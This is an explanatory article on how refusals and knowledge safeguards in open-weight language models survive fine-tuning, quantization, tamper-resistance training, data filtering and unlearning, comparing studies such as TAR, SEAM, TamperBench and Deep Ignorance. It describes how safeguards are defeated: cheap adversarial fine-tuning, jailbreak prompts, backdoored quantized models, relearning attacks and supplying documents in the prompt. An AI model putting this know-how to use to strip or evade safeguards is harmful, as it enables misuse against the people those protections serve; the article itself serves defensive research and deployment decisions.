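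Some models start with much less of this protection than others. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, whereas Ministral-8B, an earlier Mistral model, complied with 24.3%.

### What the model keeps

Refusal training does not remove what a model learned in pretraining, and a model can still recognise harmful requests after it has stopped refusing them. Cao and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning eight open-weight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on harmless data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 resulting versions.

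To see whether those 84 had lost the ability to recognise a harmful request, the researchers used probes. A probe is a simple formula that turns a model's internal activations into a score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token. The researchers chose w and b on the original model so that harmful requests scored high and harmless ones low, then applied the same w and b to every fine-tuned version. For each version, they divided the gap between the two average scores by the spread of the scores, then took the ratio of this result to the original model's. A ratio of 1 means the probe separates harmful from harmless requests as well as it did on the original model.

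At the last token of the request, the ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the ratio fell to a median of 0.38 in the versions that refused less, compared with 0.87 in the others. So the change seems to lie close to where the model starts its reply. Part of the drop is a general effect of fine-tuning, since a probe for the length of the request also became less accurate at that token. A probe also shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not be using it.

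*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues for a similar explanation, in which harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that makes a model refuse requests it recognizes as harmful. If so, refusals are easy to lose, but a deployer can probably retrain them without much trouble. A fraudster using a model that has lost them would not need to restore any missing knowledge.

### Harmless fine-tuning

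Most of the runs by Cao and colleagues were smaller than the hobbyist's. These runs used 1,600 examples and LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. The researchers did 15 such runs on each model, using five datasets and three random seeds. The table shows how often some of the models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Versions that lost refusals | Other versions |
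|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% (9 of 15) | 0.3–1.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% (9 of 15) | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% (9 of 15) | 1.4–3.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% (4 of 15) | 1.7–15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% (9 of 15) | 0.3–1.0% |

How much refusals weakened depended on the type of data. Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, weakened them in all 21 runs across seven models, with a median rise in harmful compliance of 22 points. A similar collection called Dolly did so in 18 runs, and a set of programming instructions in 15. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, except in OLMo-2-13B, where the maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

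A likely reason is that these datasets contain requests with helpful answers and no refusals, so each training step pushes the model towards answering. The hobbyist's friendly conversations are more like Alpaca than exam questions, so his model will probably lose some refusals. He also can't rely on someone else's test of the same training recipe, because runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and 26 points apart in one case. Training all the weights instead of a small added set weakened refusals more, with harmful compliance between 41% and 84% in the two models the researchers tested this way.

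Evidence on smaller models is thinner. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on the same maths problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B, which is small enough to run on a phone, and in Llama-3.1-8B. This contradicts Cao and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals after maths training. The two studies may have used different training settings. Until the difference is explained, a deployer shouldn't assume any kind of data is safe without testing the fine-tuned model.

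The hobbyist can also fine-tune with a method that protects refusals, such as RefusalGuard. It preserves the internal structure that refusals depend on, and it kept the models much safer while they still learned the maths. Another common approach is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. Both methods help only if the person fine-tuning the model knows and cares about the problem.

### Quantization

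A quantized model only approximates the one its provider tested. Third parties often make quantized copies with a single command, and many check only whether the copy still gives good answers.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* compares 51 builds of six small models. In nine of the builds, refusal rates fell by about 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. Llama 3.2 1B lost the most, 62 points under one 4-bit method, AWQ, and 68 under another, GPTQ. The format made a large difference. In the selection below, names starting with Q are formats for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, and the number after the Q is roughly the number of bits per weight. The changes are based on an AI judge's labels, which show a somewhat smaller drop in the worst cases.

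| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusal rate | Builds that failed the safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 points | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 points | 3 |
| AWQ (4 bits) | 5 | 56.8 points | 4 |
| GPTQ (4 bits) | 6 | 51.4 points | 5 |

Other studies found smaller effects, or effects in the opposite direction. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and chose the main tests before seeing the data. On 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round refusals), Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that sounded like jailbreaks, so the lower compliance didn't reflect better judgement.

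By contrast, Qwen2.5-3B's harmful output rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, according to an AI judge, in a stress test of how firmly a model holds to a refusal. Based on Kaya's own labels, the rise was 19 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no clear change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether refusals change because of the size of the rounding errors or their pattern. Kaya built models with weights w + k·e, where w is the original weights and e is the error added by quantization. Setting k to 1 gives the quantized model, 2 doubles the error and −1 reverses it. Refusal behaviour changed almost in proportion to k, and reversing the error reversed the effect. When Kaya shuffled the errors among the weights, or replaced them with random noise of the same size, the effects averaged close to zero. Two 4-bit files of the same model can therefore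 behave differently, and the number of bits is a poor guide to which is safer. For example, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format did not shift refusals in either of the models that had changed under other quantization methods.

This may partly explain why studies disagree even about a single model. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* reports that AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused plainly harmful requests 21 to 23 points less often, whereas Kaya's 4-bit copy refused jailbreaks more often. The two studies used different prompts and different conversion tools. In medicine, *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that two of five models lost a substantial share of their refusals at 4 bits. The refusal rate of one of them, Meditron-7B, fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, while that of Llama-3.1-8B improved slightly. The models' refusal rates already ranged from 10%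 to 75% at 16 bits, so the choice of model mattered more than the compression.

A high rate of unsafe answers from a quantized model doesn't show that quantization caused it, because the full-precision model may give unsafe answers just as often. Nakka and colleagues found that three of seven models on phones answered more than 80% of plainly harmful requests, but they didn't compare those rates with rates for the full-precision versions.

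The school developer can deal with most of this uncertainty by testing the exact file she ships. Testing the 16-bit original isn't enough, partly because researchers have shown that someone can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized. She should compare overall refusal rates rather than single answers. In Kaya's tests, even an 8-bit copy changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and left the overall rate about the same.

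### Tamper resistance as a cost

Accidental loss is a matter of luck and care, whereas a hostile holder will keep trying until the refusals are gone. Since enough training will undo any safeguard in the weights, the useful question is how much that costs. For a model with weights θ, tamper resistance can be written as:

cost(θ) = the smallest cost(a) for which harm(a(θ)) ≥ h and skill(a(θ)) ≥ s

Here, a is any modification, and a(θ) is the resulting model. The threshold h is the level of harmful compliance that the holder wants, and s is the minimum general ability the model needs to remain useful. Cost can mean training steps, computing time, money, data or expertise, and a safeguard's cost may be high by one measure and low by another.

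Without the condition on skill, a model whose weights had been overwritten with noise would count as perfectly tamper-resistant, even though it would be useless. A tester could also mistake a ruined model for a dangerous one. In one experiment that set no limit on lost ability, Qwen3-8B became highly compliant, but its score on a general test fell from 59% to 18%.

Safeguards also can't make an attacker spend more than his cheapest alternative would cost. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) excludes attackers who would spend a large fraction of the model's pretraining cost, since they could train their own model without safeguards. A fraudster usually has a far cheaper alternative, because he can switch to another open-weight model that refuses less.

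### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The idea is to choose weights that keep the model useful and that still behave safely after somebody has modified them. In symbols, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise:

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

L_TR measures how unsafe the model is after a simulated modification, and the training averages it over several kinds of modification. L_retain measures how much ordinary ability the unmodified model has lost. The two λ values set the weight of each term.

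TAR starts from a model that already has ordinary safeguards and repeats the following steps:

1. Simulate a modification by fine-tuning a temporary copy for 64 steps.
2. Measure how unsafe the modified copy has become.
3. Work out which small change to the copy's weights would make it safer, and apply that change to the original weights.
4. Adjust the original weights to preserve performance on ordinary text, and to keep their internal activations close to those of the starting model.

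In step 3, TAR approximates by treating the changes from the simulated training as a fixed shift from the original weights, so it can apply a correction calculated at the shifted weights directly to the original ones. An exact calculation would have to trace how each original weight influenced all 64 steps of the simulated training, which would take a great deal of computation.

The choice of λ determines how much ability the provider gives up. Suppose one set of weights has an L_TR of 3 and an L_retain of 1, while a second set, safer but less able, has an L_TR of 1 and an L_retain of 1.5. With λ_TR = 0.1 and λ_retain = 1, the totals are 1.3 and 1.6. Training minimizes the total, so it favors the more able model. With λ_TR = 4, the totals are 13 and 5.5, so it favors the safer one. These losses are invented, but Tamirisa and colleagues used a λ_TR of 0.1 for refusals and 4 for hazardous biology,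 with a different measure of safety in each case.

The choice of that measure also matters. When the researchers tried one that rewarded the model for making the attacker's training go badly, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps, and the attacker quickly recovered. For hazardous knowledge, they had more success training the modified copy to be as uncertain as possible. For refusals, they trained it to prefer a refusal to a compliant answer.

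They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The biology figures come from multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%.

| | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that succeed after tampering | 72.5% | 63.9% |
| Conversation score before tampering, out of 10 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Hazardous biology questions answered correctly after tampering | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| General knowledge questions answered correctly before tampering | 67.3% | 54.7% |

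By its developers' own figures, TAR did little to preserve refusals, and most harmful prompts still succeeded after tampering. It did much better at keeping hazardous knowledge inaccessible. In both cases, TAR made the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks even before any tampering.

### Models that break when someone tampers with them

A self-destructing model is supposed to lose its usefulness if somebody trains it to be harmful. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) credits the concept to a 2023 proposal by Henderson and colleagues and develops a version for language models called SEAM.

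SEAM works on gradients. A gradient is the list of directions in which the weights would have to move to increase a loss, and training moves them the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for ordinary ones. If someone takes one training step of size η on harmful examples, the loss on ordinary tasks changes by approximately:

−η × |g_a| × |g_b| × cos(g_a, g_b)

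The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways. In an ordinary model, Wang and colleagues found the two kinds of gradient hard to tell apart along the directions they plotted, which may help explain why harmless training can damage refusals. SEAM pushes the cosine below zero, so that each step towards harmful behaviour makes the model worse at everything else.

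If both gradients have length 2, the step size is 0.01 and the cosine between them is −0.5, one step raises the ordinary loss by 0.02. A hundred such steps would raise it by about 2 if nothing else changed, and the typical probability the model gives to the correct next word would fall to about a seventh of its original value.

The full training objective has three parts:

L = L_ul + α × L_up + β × L_sd

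L_sd is the cosine. L_ul pushes the model away from harmful answers, so that a tamperer needs more steps and damages the model more in taking them. L_up trains the model to refuse the same requests. Without L_up, the model's general ability collapsed before any tampering. Calculating exactly how the cosine responds to each weight would take too much computing power for a large model, so SEAM estimates it by moving the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

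SEAM reduces a model's general ability much less than TAR does. Llama-2-7B averaged 51.6% on general tests before SEAM and 50.8% after it, and it still learned new harmless tasks about as well. Wang and colleagues tampered with both the original and SEAM-trained models, using types of harmful content left out of SEAM's training.

| Strength of tampering | Ordinary model: harmfulness | Ordinary model: general score | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general score |
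|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Medium | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Strong | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The SEAM model stayed useful and fairly safe under weak tampering, but under strong tampering it stopped giving informative answers at all. Wang and colleagues report similar behaviour in other models, including two with 3 billion parameters.

The SEAM paper acknowledges that it doesn't cover every attack by someone who knows about the trap and tries to change the model's behaviour while preserving its abilities. SEAM withstood the few such attacks its developers tried, but they may not be the best people to defeat it. A self-destructing base model might also obstruct legitimate work, such as Mistral's training of Shieldstral on a great deal of harmful text to make it a better classifier.

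### Independent tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) raised early doubts about the developers' own tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used several case studies to show that tests of these defences can easily make them look more durable than they are. The researchers recommended that developers limit their claims to narrow, clearly defined threats. At the time, each defence was tested with different attacks and measures, so the results could not be compared.

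*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by running a common set of tests on 21 models. It is the same study as the widely reported Waterloo and FAR.AI test, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Five of the models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that researchers had hardened against attack, and the other 16 are base and chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. All 21 have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are directly relevant to edge devices.

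Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 combinations of settings for each kind. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each kind of tampering they kept the most harmful result, but counted it only if the model had lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test.

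Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering, so a fraudster using it would have had little refusal behavior to remove. Limited tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, which suggests that small size doesn't cause the weakness.

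The defences made little difference. The published TAR model reduced the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but it got only 18% on the general test even before tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because TAR's answers often left out the letter of the chosen option, but allowing for this raised its score only to 24%.

Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defences, using the settings each defence's developers recommended. Four of them left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two chat models. One of the four, SDD, is designed, like SEAM, to make a model give poor answers once someone trains it to be harmful. Hossain and colleagues did not test SEAM, so the evidence for it still comes from its developers.

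How much safer TAR looks depends on the grader. An AI judge applying a written rubric rated the published TAR model only modestly safer than the original after tampering. A second grader, a small model trained for the task, gave TAR an average harmfulness score of 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the original. Even if the second grader is right, TAR's loss of ability would make it a poor choice for a homework app.

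*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measured a model's resistance throughout an attack instead of only at the end. A model that stays safe for 400 training steps delays an attacker longer than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful. The paper multiplied a safety score by a general ability score every 100 steps and used the area under the resulting curve as the measure of resistance. Safety meant failing to answer questions about hazardous biology, so these tests concern knowledge more than refusals.

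TAR came last of 11 models, with a score of 0.145, while an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. TAR was very safe throughout but had little ability left. The best hardened model scored 0.321, but its lead over the undefended model is too small to mean much when each test had only 100 questions. The measure treats a collapse in ability as a failure, so it would also penalize SEAM, which relies on that collapse to deter attackers.

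A review of the wider literature by Casper and colleagues found that ordinary safety training usually gives way within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Developers of defences often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in other researchers' tests the best last only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Dan Hendrycks, who helped develop TAR, co-wrote the review, so the estimate doesn't come only from critics of the approach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also gives a figure of several hundred steps for methods that try to make a model forget, which shows that the estimate is widely accepted but adds no new test.

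### What the extra effort buys

Several hundred steps take very little computing time. If, for illustration, a step takes one second on a rented graphics processor that costs $3 an hour, 500 steps would take about eight minutes and cost 42 cents, and 10,000 steps would take under three hours and cost about $8. For the computing to cost $10,000, a safeguard would have to last 12 million steps. These figures are in line with the minutes and tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues suggest. They add that suitable training data might be harder to get than computing time, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle it is.

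A fraudster may not even have to alter the model himself, since he can download a copy that somebody else has altered. To prevent this, tamper resistance would have to stop the most capable person willing to share an altered copy, and no tested method comes close to doing so.

However, most people who casually misuse a model never look for an altered copy. A pupil who types something nasty into the homework app is using whatever model the developer installed. If that model still refuses, the refusal works, even if an expert could easily have removed it. For this pupil and the developer, it matters most that refusals survive ordinary compression and adaptation.

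The defences do better against milder fine-tuning than against determined attackers. Hossain and colleagues tested a weakened form of tampering, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. When they tuned a defence called Booster against it, the harmfulness of the tampered model fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for a Llama base model. Another defence, CRL, reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Wang and colleagues report a larger effect for SEAM. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, an ordinary Llama-2-7B reached a harmfulness score of 76.6%, compared with 9.5% for the SEAM version, which kept its general abilities.

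Those results are relevant to a hobbyist who trains on chat logs without reading all of them. But they are less certain than they look, because Hossain and colleagues chose Booster's settings to resist the same attack they then tested, and SEAM's figures come from its developers.

Hardening a model reduces its general ability for everyone who uses it, including people who would never have tampered with it. On a server, a provider could make up the loss by running a larger model. The school developer can't do this if the larger model doesn't fit on her pupils' phones. A defence that reduced ability as much as TAR does would make little sense for her, because it would make her tutor much weaker and delay a fraudster by only minutes. A defence with the smaller loss reported for SEAM might be worth having even if it only protected against accidents.

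A provider can also reduce accidental loss of refusals without changing the model. It could publish its own 4-bit files and report their refusal rates next to the original's. It could also offer a small set of refusal examples to mix into fine-tuning data and a short test to run afterwards. Hobbyists might well use these if they came with the model and took ten minutes.

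## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that it could answer. A provider can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model so that it is unable to answer them. A pupil using the homework app might not notice the difference, but someone fine-tuning the weights would, because they would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

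Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model helps only when the harm depends on knowledge that is hard to find. Making a virus spread more easily requires specialised facts, but writing a fraudulent email requires fluent English, which no provider would remove. Most of the research is therefore about biological weapons and has little relevance to the fraud and harassment that a 3B model is more likely to be used for.

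### A filter for biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text without dangerous biology. They built a filter with two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological weapons. A program searched every training document for those terms and kept the 92% or so that contained fewer than two.
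2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain dangerous material. The filter removed those that scored above a threshold.

Because a simple word search handled most documents, the classifier used only about 0.83% of the computing needed to train a model. The whole run took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, which would cost roughly $8,600 at $3 an hour each. The share would be higher for a smaller model, since the model takes less computing to train but the classifier has to process the same amount of text. It would be about 1.9% for a 3B model trained on the same text.

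The models learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. A strict version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the web text and 9% of the later material. A milder version used the classifier on the later material and removed 5% of it. Both versions removed a good deal of harmless biology because the researchers preferred that to missing dangerous material.

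The researchers measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is close to bioweapons work but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on these questions without that knowledge by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing at random. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension were about as good as the unfiltered model's. Hardening a model with TAR, by contrast, had noticeably reduced its general knowledge.

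The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the dangerous text over about 10,000 steps. The models learned some of it but stayed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost only around $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands, but they think good training material would be harder to get. Their own material came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help, though nobody has measured this.

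When the researchers fine-tuned a filtered model on Wikipedia articles, its knowledge of dangerous biology did not improve. The hobbyist's fine-tuning on friendly conversations should not restore that knowledge either.

These research models handled only text, had no chat training, and were less capable than other open-weight models of their size. A more skilled attacker might also recover more than these attacks did.

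### Filtering single words

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried a finer filter on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. Models of that size have too little knowledge of weapons for a useful test, so the researchers removed medicine instead and tried to keep biology.

A harmless document may contain one dangerous paragraph. A filter that works on whole documents must either remove the harmless text too or keep the dangerous paragraph, so Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, in this case medical ones. In one version, the tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In another, they replaced the tokens in the input with a placeholder.

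They measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

Replacing tokens slowed the largest model's learning of medical text by a factor of more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model could match its performance on that text with less than one seven-thousandth of the training. Filtering whole documents slowed learning by a factor of about 30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging because a safeguard that weakened as models got larger would soon be obsolete.

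The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They also withstood hostile fine-tuning about ten times better than a model treated with a leading unlearning method. The models with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, despite a worry that a model must know a subject to recognise requests it should refuse.

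The experiment also shows the drawback of a broad filter. These models were about a tenth as likely to answer the public's common health questions correctly, so a health worker with no internet connection would want the unfiltered model.

### Facts and attitudes

Filtering has not always worked. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it made little difference to gpt-oss. They suspect that success depends on how the filtering is done. But model cards often omit how much data the provider removed and how much computing it spent on filtering, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong. One possible cause is that the filter missed documents. Larger models also learn more from each example, and it is unclear whether they therefore need more thorough filtering. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still work if they set it to remove more text, but their largest model was far smaller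 than gpt-oss-120b.

Casper and colleagues find that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. They don't explain why it fails on narrow topics. Perhaps a model can infer much of a narrow topic from the rest of the field, which the filter doesn't remove.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing the worst examples from training data doesn't prevent toxicity because rudeness or willingness to help with a crime takes no precise knowledge. A model can learn a precise technical fact, by contrast, only from the few documents that contain it. A model may even need to have seen abuse to recognise and avoid it. In two earlier studies, models trained on text without toxic material were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models that had seen it. The explanation fits the results so far,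 but the researchers present it as a hypothesis.

This is discouraging for the homework app, because its developer worries mostly about tone and suitability. Providers do filter training text for unsuitable content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data from a new model's training text, and leaves filters for individual harms to later work. Such filtering may well reduce how much unsuitable content the model produces unprompted, but the developer would still need refusals and a classifier.

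### Unlearning

Many providers have already trained their models on everything. Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge afterwards, without the expense of starting again. A common method, RMU, changes the weights to minimise:

L = |h(x_d) − c·u|² + α × |h(x_o) − h₀(x_o)|²

Here h is the model's internal activations at one layer, and h₀ is the same activations before unlearning. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text, x_d, towards a fixed random direction u, scaled by a constant c, so that later layers receive meaningless input. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text, x_o, close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

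After unlearning, a model fails questions about the dangerous subject, but a little further training usually brings the answers back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning tests on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, in biology and cybersecurity. The version made with the unlearning method RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one made with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some versions regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour. Smaller models do no better. *BLADE* (2026) tests a new unlearning method on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. One pass of training on the material the models were supposed to forget undid some of the unlearning, for both the new method and its main rival.

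Two experiments suggest that retraining an unlearned model on the forgotten material recovers knowledge it still holds, rather than teaching it afresh. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning an unlearned model on biology also restored its knowledge of hacking, which biology texts could not have taught it. O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's internal response to dangerous text. The same articles did not give the filtered models dangerous knowledge, so the circuit-broken model must have had it in its weights all along.

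Researchers disagree about how closely new training must relate to the removed knowledge to restore it. *Beyond Forgetting* reports that a small number of unrelated examples restored nothing, whereas *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which barely related data was enough. The methods and the amount of training differ, and either could explain the different results.

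*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a reason why further training can restore unlearned knowledge. A few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations. Existing unlearning methods mostly make changes along these directions, and further training easily reverses them. Changes along the minor directions last longer, so the researchers designed a method that targets those directions. They report that much less knowledge returned, but other groups have not yet tested the method.

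Distillation may avoid the problem, and providers often make edge models this way. Rathi and Radford cite work in which researchers applied unlearning to one model and then trained a new one, from random weights, to imitate it. The new model copied the first one's behaviour without receiving the knowledge still hidden in it. The researchers tested this only on models of up to 500 million parameters and with up to 500 steps of hostile training. The method also wouldn't work for a model made like Mistral's Ministral 3, which started from the pruned weights of a larger model and so probably inherited much of that model's knowledge.

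### A textbook in the prompt

A model trained on data with a subject filtered out can still understand text about that subject in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Because the questions were designed to be easy with the abstract, the test doesn't show whether a filtered model could plan laboratory work from a textbook.

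Circuit breaking has the opposite strengths, because it interferes with dangerous text wherever the text comes from.

| Attempt to get dangerous biology from the model | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on harmless text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Fine-tune on dangerous biology | Holds longest | Weaker |
| Put the answer in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tune and put the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

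Models with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than models with either alone, but they also failed when the researchers fine-tuned them and supplied the text.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down the problem in a footnote, arguing that anyone who could give a model a search tool could use the tool themselves. O'Brien (2026) has since withdrawn that argument. He points out that he already knows how to code, yet AI agents that run his experiments around the clock still help him enormously. He now fears that the study was too optimistic and that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. His co-author Casper had told the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". That overstates the results, since the models did learn something from hostile training.

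Someone who lacks only a fact can look it up without a model, but someone who has the papers and lacks the time or skill to follow them gains a great deal from a model that reads and plans for them. Current 3B models are not very good at long technical work, so for now the footnote's argument is probably stronger for phones than for large models. It will weaken as small models improve.

A reader of O'Brien's posts raised a related objection, that a clever enough model could work out the missing facts from general physics and chemistry. No filter could remove that ability without also removing the reasoning that makes the model useful. Again, a small model is less able to work out such facts than a large one.

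On an offline phone, the model can use only its weights and the text stored on the device. If the weights contain nothing about a dangerous subject, a pupil can't get that information from the model unless the pupil or the developer supplies a document. A determined user can copy a manual onto the phone. At Shieldstral's speed on an iPhone, a 30,000-token manual would take about nine minutes to process, and a laptop would probably be faster. Filtering therefore protects well against casual questions but only slightly delays someone who already has a manual.

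A model on a connected phone can look up the missing knowledge in seconds if the app gives it a search tool. But search also restores some control, because the school developer can limit it to approved sites and the search company can see the queries and refuse some of them. These controls give Mistral no power over the model, and a hostile person who has the model can choose a different search tool.

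### The same knowledge for attack and defence

In biology, the dangerous knowledge is a fairly distinct body of facts that a provider can remove. Filtering is harder in cybersecurity because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw needs to understand how an attacker would use it. Casper and colleagues list this problem as an open question.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has tried filtering dangerous knowledge out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with around 3 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 1.5 TB, which is too large for an edge device. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that misusing the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise. However, Moonshot is one of the few providers to have published a comparison with and without the filter.

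*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's models got steadily better at breaking into software as the company expanded their later training. Moonshot traced this to security material in general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. For the open-weight release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on software with recently disclosed flaws, including the Linux kernel. The model was given the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and it succeeded if it got the program to run code of the model's choosing.

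The filtered model solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filter. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 42% and 54%, and the filtered model would need four or five attempts to match what the other achieved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts might not close the whole gap, but the comparison suggests that the filter only slightly hinders an attacker who keeps trying. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3.

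Part of the reason may be that Moonshot applied the filter late in training. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. In that case, Moonshot withheld further security training from a model that had already learned the subject, which is a much weaker measure than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Breaking into software is also partly a general skill, since a model that can read unfamiliar code, guess how it might fail and test the guess has most of the skills it needs.

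Outside tests suggest that a great deal of ability remained. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the model matched Anthropic's hosted Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Refusals are unlikely to prevent people from using this ability. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to attack software when the British institute and CAISI, a US government testing centre, examined it.

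Moonshot said it wanted only to keep open weights from pushing hacking ability beyond what already existed. It argues that defenders need capable models too, especially to check old software that nobody has reviewed for years. The result is consistent with Moonshot's aim, since Mythos 5 was already several months old. But O'Brien considers the filter's effect weak and worries that headlines make it sound stronger.

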